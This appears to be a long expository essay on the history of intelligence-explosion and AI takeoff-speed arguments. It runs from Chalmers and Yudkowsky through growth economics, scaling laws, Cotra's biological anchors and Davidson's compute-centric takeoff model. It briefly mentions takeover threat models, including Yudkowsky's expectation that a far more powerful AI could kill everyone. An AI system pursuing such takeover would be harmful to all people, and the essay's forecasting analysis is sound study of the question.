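In the same year, Chalmers analyzed Good's argument and named the assumption that anyone using such a model would have to justify. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Chalmers thought the most serious threat to the thesis was perhaps diminishing returns, as in the earlier example where each gain is half the one before.

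Whether the thesis is true depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each is twice as intelligent as the one before. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers accepted that almost any measure for which the argument works has a rescaled version for which it fails. He therefore required a measure that fits the ordinary idea of intelligence, a requirement that relies heavily on intuition. He also offered a version of the argument that doesn't depend on general intelligence, in which machines use a narrower ability, such as programming, to create machines with more of that ability, and other abilities rise with it.

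Chalmers believed the thesis mainly because small differences between designers seem to matter a lot. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from an average person's, but Turing designed a computer. This is some evidence for one large step, but not for 49 such steps. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis.

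### Yudkowsky's multiplication factor

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to start on the problem Sandberg had identified. The paper examines the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning what an AI gains by using its improved thinking to improve itself further.

Yudkowsky described this return using k, the multiplication factor from his old example of a nuclear chain reaction. This factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and the reaction grows only if k is above 1. The speed of growth also depends on how soon the new neutrons emerge. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the "prompt" neutrons alone, which emerge immediately, the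 level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky then set out three positions on AI, each with its own value of k and its own argument.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself might gain only log(1,000), or 6.908 units. Reinvesting that raises the total gain to only 6.915, and reinvesting again adds almost nothing. In that case, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy, and hiring people would remain cheaper than building AI.

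A k slightly above 1 gives "intelligence combustion". Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, who had argued in 2008 that feedback loops usually add up to exponential growth. In this scenario, one AI would be a small addition to an economy of seven billion people. Growth would speed up as AI labour got cheaper, but gradually enough for people to have some chance to react.

Yudkowsky expected prompt k to be far above 1, citing evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so substantial gains in intelligence apparently didn't require exponentially more selection. He also repeated his 2008 argument that an AI, unlike people, could redesign its own mind, and added that it could do so without waiting for a new chip factory.

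The historical evidence is mixed. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in its rating, which suggests that an AI's self-improvement would slow down. But better algorithms allowed the program Deep Rybka 3 to achieve a rating about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, using about a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky argued that these facts can't be competing examples of one universal growth curve, since they are all true at once. He wanted a causal model that would explain them, which he called microfoundations. For chess, such a model might predict a program's strength from its computing power and the hours programmers had spent on it.

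### The programme he proposed

Yudkowsky suggested three steps toward such a model. The first was to write each person's position separately as growth curves, precise enough that anyone could calculate the consequences. Each person would also say which curves history had already ruled out. For instance, someone who expects a fizzle would have to give a curve of diminishing returns and show that it is compatible with human evolution.

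Yudkowsky's next proposed step was to build a common model that could represent everyone's position, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes. Researchers would then build a single model broad enough to include something like the truth. They would give simpler curves more initial weight, adjust the weights to fit history, and see what the remaining curves predicted for AI. Yudkowsky expected this to answer a few yes-or-no questions, but not to give a date or a speed.

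He didn't complete any of these steps. In the long middle part of the paper, he defends a fast takeoff with informal arguments about brain size, thinking speed and population, and at the end he invites others to do the formal work. He guessed that the full programme would take a PhD thesis or a funded team. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also presented the 93-page paper as an open problem in its announcement, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013).

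Yudkowsky had already said what result he expected. He wrote that history falsifies most regular growth curves that don't lead to a fast takeoff, but he never wrote down the curves, so nobody could check this claim. He acknowledged the risk of bias, admitting that if a trustworthy-looking model gave the opposite answer, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) split the problem into two quantities:

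rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply after what he called the crossover, the point beyond which most of the effort comes from the AI itself.

In one of his examples, a constant amount of outside effort doubles an AI's ability every 18 months, which requires recalcitrance to fall as ability rises. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much effort as everyone else combined, and its contribution then grows with its ability. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover.

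The same 18-month doublings could also have occurred if outside effort was doubling every 18 months while recalcitrance stayed constant. In that case, the AI's contribution leaves growth close to exponential, with no singularity. Bostrom gave neither effort nor recalcitrance a unit, so his ratio can't be used to tell which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have to measure how much effort went into past progress.

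### Why a fixed research staff slows down

Economists had been working on that measurement for other reasons. Jones's 1995 equation describes how research produces new ideas. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The duplication parameter λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and lower if they get in one another's way. With λ at 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by only 41%. The idea-difficulty parameter β (beta) is above 0 if improvements get harder to find as technology advances.

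Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ / A^β. If the research staff is fixed, the numerator stays constant while the denominator rises, so the growth rate falls. Suppose β is 1 and technology initially grows at 2% a year. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 100 and the third 200. Technology keeps improving, but its growth is slower than exponential.

Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. The growth rate of technology then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of the research staff. Jones argued that growth had been steady in the past because better technology had supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

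*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020; first circulated in 2017) tested whether this pattern appears in practice. It defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, and estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. It then tracked research productivity for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole.

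"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2017) found that research productivity had fallen sharply in almost every area it examined. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the whole US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. At 2% growth, output per person doubles every 35 years, so each doubling takes nearly three doublings of research effort. In Jones's equation, this makes β nearly three times λ.

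Hanson had argued in 2008 that people make the easy improvements first. The study supports this claim and gives a rate at which further improvements get harder. It doesn't show what happens when the research produces the researchers, because none of the industries in the data worked that way.

### What happens when machines do the research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) put AI into the same kind of equation. It treated research as a large collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The result depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, plenty of one input can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, unlimited data analysis wouldn't make up for a laboratory having nobody to run experiments.

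In that case, automating some of the tasks raises research output but can't make it grow without limit. The economists compare this to Baumol's cost disease, in which the essential parts of an economy that are hard to improve hold back the rest. The ceiling can still be very high. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, machines do 90% of research tasks, and the supply of machines is unlimited. People then concentrate on the remaining 10%, and research output can reach 100 times its original level. With 99% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10,000 times the original level. So a few tasks that only people can do rule out a singularity but still allow an increase that most people would call an explosion.

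Steady automation also raises the growth rate. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, still with an elasticity of 0.5, the effect eventually resembles that of a research staff growing by 4% a year. This can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but growth stays exponential, and its rate does not keep rising.

When research is fully automated, by contrast, machines supply all the labour, better technology increases output, and more output pays for more machines. Aghion and colleagues show that technology then becomes infinite in finite time if β is below 1 (in their notation, if φ = 1 − β is above 0). With β near 3, as the US figures suggest if λ is 1, automating all of research would not be enough by itself to produce this result.

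They also found that a singularity doesn't always require full automation. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and AI automates the same share b of tasks in research and in ordinary production, their condition for a singularity simplifies to b/(1 − b) > β. AI then has to automate just over a third of tasks when β is 0.5, and just over three quarters when β is 3. Raising the elasticity from slightly below 1 to exactly 1 can therefore remove a firm limit on growth, which was a problem because nobody had measured the elasticity for AI research.

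Aghion and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt the explosive cases. An AI might overcome the limits of human memory and training, but it can't create easy discoveries where none are left. Physical laws also limit some essential processes, for example by capping the efficiency of power plants. They noted that computers had become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth had not accelerated. If machines developed new products almost instantly, each would become obsolete so soon that companies might stop paying for the human part of the research.

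Their paper cites *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in a footnote and includes an example close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. In that example, a self-improving AI follows dA/dt = A^(1+ω), the basic takeoff equation with p equal to 1 + ω, and its intelligence explodes if ω is above 0. But the economists assumed ω instead of estimating it, so they were no further along than Yudkowsky on this point.

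### Checking Yudkowsky's argument against the record

Yudkowsky's k names what he and Hanson disagreed about in 2008, but nobody can calculate k from historical data because he never defined a unit of improvement. Jones's parameters are more useful here, as one of Yudkowsky's own arguments shows. He claimed that if the difficulty of improving chips had been rising fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have kept Moore's law going.

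The chip figures put λ at about five times β. Density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times in four decades, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. If AI did the research and its labour grew in step with chip density, progress would accelerate as long as λ exceeded β. For β to exceed λ, research effort would have had to grow faster than density, which rose about two-million-fold. Yudkowsky makes this point more briefly in a footnote, crediting Carl Shulman with the observation that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

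Yudkowsky's argument holds for chips, at least if researchers are the only input that matters. The same calculation for the US economy gives the opposite result, with λ little more than a third of β, so AI software has to be estimated separately.

Data from decades of steady growth are enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not λ itself. The value of λ matters separately because AI could enlarge a research staff far more suddenly than any chip company ever has. If the staff grew a hundredfold overnight, research would initially go 100 times faster with λ at 1, but only 10 times faster with λ at 0.5.

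## From insights to computing power as the driver of progress

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in people. During the 2010s, deep learning made AI research depend heavily on a second input, computing power. In deep learning, programmers set up a network of simple units instead of writing the rules a system follows, and an automatic procedure adjusts the connections between the units until the network does well on training examples. Much the same procedure works for translation, images and board games. A larger network trained on more examples usually does better but needs more computing power, so a laboratory can make progress by buying computing power as well as by having new ideas.

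In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how many deep insights AI still needed and who would find them. Deep learning turned part of that disagreement into a question about computing budgets, though they didn't argue about it in those terms until some years later.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The original AlphaGo was trained on games between human experts and used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, learned only by playing against itself, and was superhuman after three days.

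In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to improve mainly by accumulating content, but the program learned without centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. Hanson had also expected AI projects to depend on components from many other companies, but AlphaGo Zero was too simple to need them. Yudkowsky was also impressed by the speed of progress. In about two years, without any self-improvement, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. He admitted he had lost money betting against AlphaGo.

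Hanson replied that the question was how broad an AI's abilities could be. Programmers already had many simple tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as another. Most software combines many such tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He expected the same of AI with broad abilities.

Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, so a program with enough chips can produce its own practice games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million of them in its first three days. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people had needed centuries to learn it under the same conditions.

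One commenter who leaned toward Hanson said they would change their mind if they saw a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Language models soon began to improve in this way.

### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the gradual view a new basis in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the world. His definition of a slow takeoff can be tested: world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. (If the periods could overlap, any growing economy that doubled in one year would pass the test automatically.)

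An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had. In a fast takeoff, growth might jump from 3% to 3,000% a year with no period of 30% growth in between.

Christiano based his case for gradual progress on competition, not on Hanson's view of minds. He argued that if an ability makes AI much more useful, developers will pursue it early and get a weak version first. For the same reason, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. He disagreed with many of Hanson's claims about AI being messy and having many parts, and thought they distracted from the best argument for gradual progress.

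Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but no science or industry. Christiano answered that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for usefulness as engineers, whereas AI developers work directly on usefulness. Yudkowsky later replied that selection hadn't favoured nuclear engineering in humans either, yet a modest change to an ape's brain had made it possible. He concluded that designs exist in which a small change brings a huge range of new abilities. That seems right, but it leaves open whether AI developers would reach such a design suddenly or through a series of weaker but still profitable versions.

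Christiano argued for a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Scaling laws

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how bad the predictions are. The researchers trained models of many sizes and found that, when data and model size didn't hold it back, the loss followed a simple formula:

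loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Each tenfold increase in C lowers the loss by about 11%. The exact shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered much less than scale.

Under the formula, each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. Returns measured in loss therefore diminish steeply, but loss doesn't measure which tasks a model can do. GPT-3, which OpenAI released later in 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, although OpenAI hadn't trained it separately for any of these tasks. Its architecture was nearly the same as GPT-2's, but it was more than a hundred times larger.

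GPT-3 fit neither side's position in the 2008 debate well. Its broad abilities counted against Hanson's doubt that a simple architecture would be enough to produce them. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 owed its abilities to a vast amount of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense.

### Biological anchors

If capability depends on compute, then one can try to forecast AI by forecasting compute. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy did this in a 2020 report usually known as "biological anchors". She wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. The calculation has four steps:

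1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, the "anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with the length of the tasks the AI had to learn, from seconds to years. The most demanding anchor counted all the computation in animals' brains over the whole of evolution. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and combined them.
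2. Lower that requirement each year as algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how much compute a dollar will buy each year.
4. Estimate how much a developer will spend on a single training run. Transformative AI becomes affordable once this budget buys the amount of compute from the second step.

According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay about Cotra's report of the same name, Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

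Those dates now look late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to the second step. What matters in the calculation is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's assumptions had it growing about 3.6-fold a year, but later data from the research group Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. GPT-3 was roughly twelve orders of magnitude short of her requirement. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes 12. (Her median was later than 22 years because she expected growth in spending to slow down.)

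Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch's figure was about 200%. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a leading network from 2012, with 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. But efficiency turned out to improve faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on tasks like AlexNet's, where people had already found the easy gains.

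She had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. The blogger nostalgebraist objected at the time that a model with so many parts could still depend on one or two rough guesses. He was mainly worried about Moore's law and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside, but algorithms turned out to be what mattered.

### The 2021 discussions

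Yudkowsky thought the approach was mistaken, whatever numbers went into it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote an imaginary argument with Moravec, who in 1988 had predicted human-level AI for around 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and expected supercomputers to match that speed by then. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive.

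Yudkowsky argued that the compute AI needs depends on how much its builders know about making minds, and that nobody knows how much a given advance in knowledge would reduce it. Cotra let the requirement fall over time, but mostly along a smooth trend, while Yudkowsky expected someone to find a different method that made the trend irrelevant. If he was right, an estimate like Cotra's could at best give a rough upper limit on the date, which is when compute would be sufficient if nobody found a better method.

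Christiano had answered a version of this objection in September 2021, when he and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on Discord. He agreed that a single project might barely work until someone told its developers about a missing trick. But leading projects have usually found the easy improvements already, so he didn't expect one trick to put them far ahead of the previous best. He thought Go had advanced so quickly because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and that the same thing couldn't happen in an industry already spending trillions. He also argued that if an AI could explode in a day, an earlier one would have exploded over a month, years before.

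Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure AI progress and what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested taking a fixed task and tracking how much less compute it needs as technology improves. Yudkowsky said this would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important. This measure has since become the usual meaning of the software level, A, in takeoff models.

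He also rejected economic output as a measure. He expected regulation to keep early AI from changing the economy much, so growth would stay near 5% a year until a far more powerful AI killed everyone. This exposes a problem with Christiano's definition, since either a sudden jump in AI or slow government approval of its use could keep the four-year doubling from ever happening.

Yudkowsky conceded that events had surprised him. In a comment that month, he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. A few weeks earlier, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he had said he was very unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise.

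He took this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view was. It also weakened part of his case, because in 2008 he had expected fast gains to come from recursive self-improvement. He now thought that scaling alone might take AI to human level or beyond, and that the world might then have such systems for a while before any intelligence explosion began, much of which a gradualist could accept.

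### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, but they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem.

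On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that its model had earned a gold-medal score on the International Math Olympiad. According to the company's description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems but not the last and hardest. Christiano confirmed that the gold-medal forecast had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour.

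Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability Christiano had, so Christiano awarded him one "bit" of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. The result is weak evidence of who understands AI better, because both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano had warned in advance that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. But he had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, or by somewhat less if the hardest problems remained unsolved.

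How the model won is more informative. Some commenters on the bet had expected specialised programs to collect most of the points, for instance by turning geometry problems into algebra. OpenAI instead used a general language model and credited new training methods and more computing time per answer. The result therefore depended on both new ideas and more compute, and the bet provided no way to separate their effects.

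### Where recent progress has come from

Kaplan, the first author of the scaling-laws paper, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In December 2026, as its chief science officer, he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a thousand times the total for GPT-3, which was released six years earlier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Anyone who relied on those estimates would have credited chips with gains that came from better algorithms.

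Outside estimates of algorithms' share of growth in effective compute are large but vary. Epoch's figure of 10.7-fold yearly growth combines about 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, so algorithms account for 46% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that efficiency grew about sixfold a year, which would raise the share to 58% if physical compute still grew 3.6-fold.

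*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler measure. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is nine or ten doublings of training efficiency, about half of the twenty doublings Hanson imagined in 2008, though each one halves training time and doesn't necessarily make an AI twice as effective. The paper lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

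One reason the estimates differ is that some ideas improve efficiency more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, starting from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gain came from, they removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations from the literature multiplied this by less than ten, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

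Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, with transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. By extrapolating to larger models, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from this change.

This makes it hard to divide progress cleanly between ideas and chips. Suppose a new design needs half as much compute as the old one in small models but only a twentieth as much in large ones. If a laboratory adopts the design and then buys more chips to train larger models, its measured efficiency advantage rises from twofold to twentyfold with no further new ideas.

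The transformer partly fits Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of progress through insight. Eight researchers published a fairly simple change of architecture, and it improved almost everything language models do. But it didn't let a small project with ordinary computers overtake everyone else, because most of its value appeared only in very large training runs. Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work at scale. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. The evidence therefore supports the importance of ideas, but not the view, hopeful or fearful, in 2008 that a few of them could replace scale.

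The supply of chips and the flow of new ideas have grown together throughout the deep-learning era, so the historical record can't show how quickly ideas would keep coming if the chip supply stopped growing. A software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data speed up AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed, depends on that rate. In experiments on small models, algorithmic gains were less than 100-fold over eleven years, or no more than 52% a year, far below the usual estimates for frontier models. However, a laboratory today would start with far more compute than those experiments used, and could look for ideas that only help at that scale.

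## Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model

Cotra's forecast treated progress in algorithms and chips as steady trends. But if AI starts doing some of the research, those trends should steepen before anyone builds human-level AI. Davidson extended her method to allow for this and to estimate how long takeoff would last. He released a draft in January 2023, and Epoch AI turned his model into a website where anyone can change the inputs. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the equations, describes the model as combining Cotra's biological anchors with economic models of automation, such as the one by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

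### Distance divided by speed

The calculation starts from the effective compute in the world's largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient, chips deliver twice as much computation per dollar, and a developer spends five times as much, effective compute rises 20-fold. The three growth rates add on a logarithmic scale, so Davidson could estimate each one separately.

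Takeoff time is then roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the effective-compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 to 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms. He based this on loose evidence, such as how much language models improve with size, and thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

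To estimate the speed, he first assumed that developers used their AI only for demonstrations, so people still did all the research. He guessed that world spending on AI chips would double about every three years, partly from how fast countries had expanded munitions production in wartime. He estimated from past research spending and its results that computing power per dollar would also double about every three years at first, and then faster. Software efficiency would double every 2.2 years. Together these trends give growth of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.5.

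Early in takeoff, developers can go faster by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. This raises the speed to about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, until the share reaches a ceiling. Davidson took 0.5 as the average, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. (One order of magnitude at 0.7 and three at 0.4 would take nearly nine.)

The full model also includes complications such as the delay between designing a better chip and manufacturing it. In this model, takeoff takes about 12 years if AI provides no help.

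### Three feedback loops

AI automation shortens those 12 years to about five. Better AI does part of the work of improving algorithms and designing chips. It also raises world output, which leaves more money for training runs. For example, if world economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster.

At each small time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts that into the share of tasks that AI can perform. It then calculates how much software and chips improve and world output grows with that much automation, and the new values determine effective compute at the next step.

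Human investment also grows faster once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, because investors and governments "wake up" to its potential. Annual growth in human effort on chip research rises from 4% to about 17%, and on software research from 20% to 25%.

The model includes a rule for how much partial automation helps. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a research project. People can then spend all their time on the other half and do twice as much of it. AI does at least as much of its half as people used to, so the project goes twice as fast. Running more copies of the AI speeds the project up further, but by less and less, because the human half increasingly limits its speed. Under Davidson's best guess about how well one task can make up for another, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks makes the project at most eight times as fast.

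In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)^3:

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |
| 90% | 10× | 1,000× |

The exponent of 3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. With the elasticity of 0.5 in the earlier example, the exponent would be 2.

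Some work also requires equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, the model treats the computing power used for experiments as this equipment. For the other sectors, Davidson's "wild guess" was that with unlimited AI but no extra equipment, world output would rise about sixfold and chip research would progress about 100 times faster.

Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, because AI has so much code to train on and few regulations stand in the way. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he considered the start of takeoff, when AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy. If it can also do 20% of AI research, research goes about 1.3 times as fast. If it can already do 40%, the speedup is about 1.8 times. These gains grow as AI takes over more tasks, and together they shorten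 takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

### From five years to three

The five-year figure uses a single best guess for every input. Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 runs. He correlated some inputs, so that a run with fast-growing spending on software research usually had fast-growing spending on chip research too. He also redrew any combination implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which he thought was clearly false at the time.

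That last rule excludes wide gaps when human-level AI is fairly easy to train, because they would put the 20% mark below the AI that already existed. Excluding those cases lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work lowered the median takeoff further, to about three years.

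Davidson adjusted his estimates by eye. He raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points to allow for sudden jumps. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general to allow for delays in deploying AI, moving workers to new tasks and gathering data.

| Percentile | Simulations, whole economy (years) | Adjusted, whole economy (years) | Adjusted, AI research only (years) |
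|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 25 |

The last column covers software and chip research and measures takeoff from the point when AI can do 20% of that work. Takeoff is longer by this measure because the starting point is earlier.

In the companion post, Davidson called his probabilities "not robust". He meant that new arguments could easily change them, and that he would probably look back on them as unreasonable even given what he knew at the time.

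### Gradual progress can be fast

Davidson's model shows that takeoff can be gradual without being slow, though people in the debate had often used the two words interchangeably. Progress is continuous in all the simulations, yet a tenth of them go from 20% to full automation in less than ten months. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even if progress was continuous. One reviewer compared this to Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope but is too steep to ski down safely.

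The median doubling times in the simulations show how the pace changes:

| Years before full automation | Software efficiency doubles in | Computing power per dollar doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

Five years before the end, software is improving only slightly faster than it was ten years before. One year before the end, it doubles every ten weeks. Davidson pointed out that the model probably makes world output grow too fast because it leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

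Davidson's model changed the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky by treating continuity and speed as separate questions. Christiano had argued that takeoff would be continuous and therefore fairly slow. Davidson agreed that it would probably be continuous but was less sure that it would be slow. The first part of his full report, *Takeoff speeds report*, restates Christiano's four-year-doubling test as the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next. Christiano's best guess had been that each doubling would take about half as long as the one before, a ratio of about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 and put the chance of one above 8 at more than 20%. All five doublings since 1913 had ratios below 2.

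Davidson's expectations for the period after full automation were closer to Yudkowsky's. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year unless people chose to slow down. In one of his rough calculations, doubling software efficiency at that point takes four million researcher-years, 100 times the 2023 figure, but developers can run 100 million AIs, each as productive as a human researcher. The doubling would then take about two weeks, and Davidson allowed a month.

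Davidson presented the model as one way to put numbers on Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It supplies the kind of growth curves Yudkowsky had asked for, but only for AI that improves through existing methods. Yudkowsky's main worry was that someone would discover a much better method. Davidson estimated about a 6% chance that AI would make a sudden jump around human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. His simulations leave such jumps out.

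### Which inputs matter most

Davidson tested each input by moving it from a conservative value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The training requirement for human-level AI affected takeoff speed most, followed by the effective-compute gap, then the duplication parameter and the returns to software research.

In Davidson's model, takeoff is faster if human-level AI is easier to build. The gap has to fit between existing AI and human-level AI, so it can't be very wide if human-level AI is easy to build. Takeoff also starts sooner, while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers have more room to scale up quickly. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from 10^36 operations to 10^31, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

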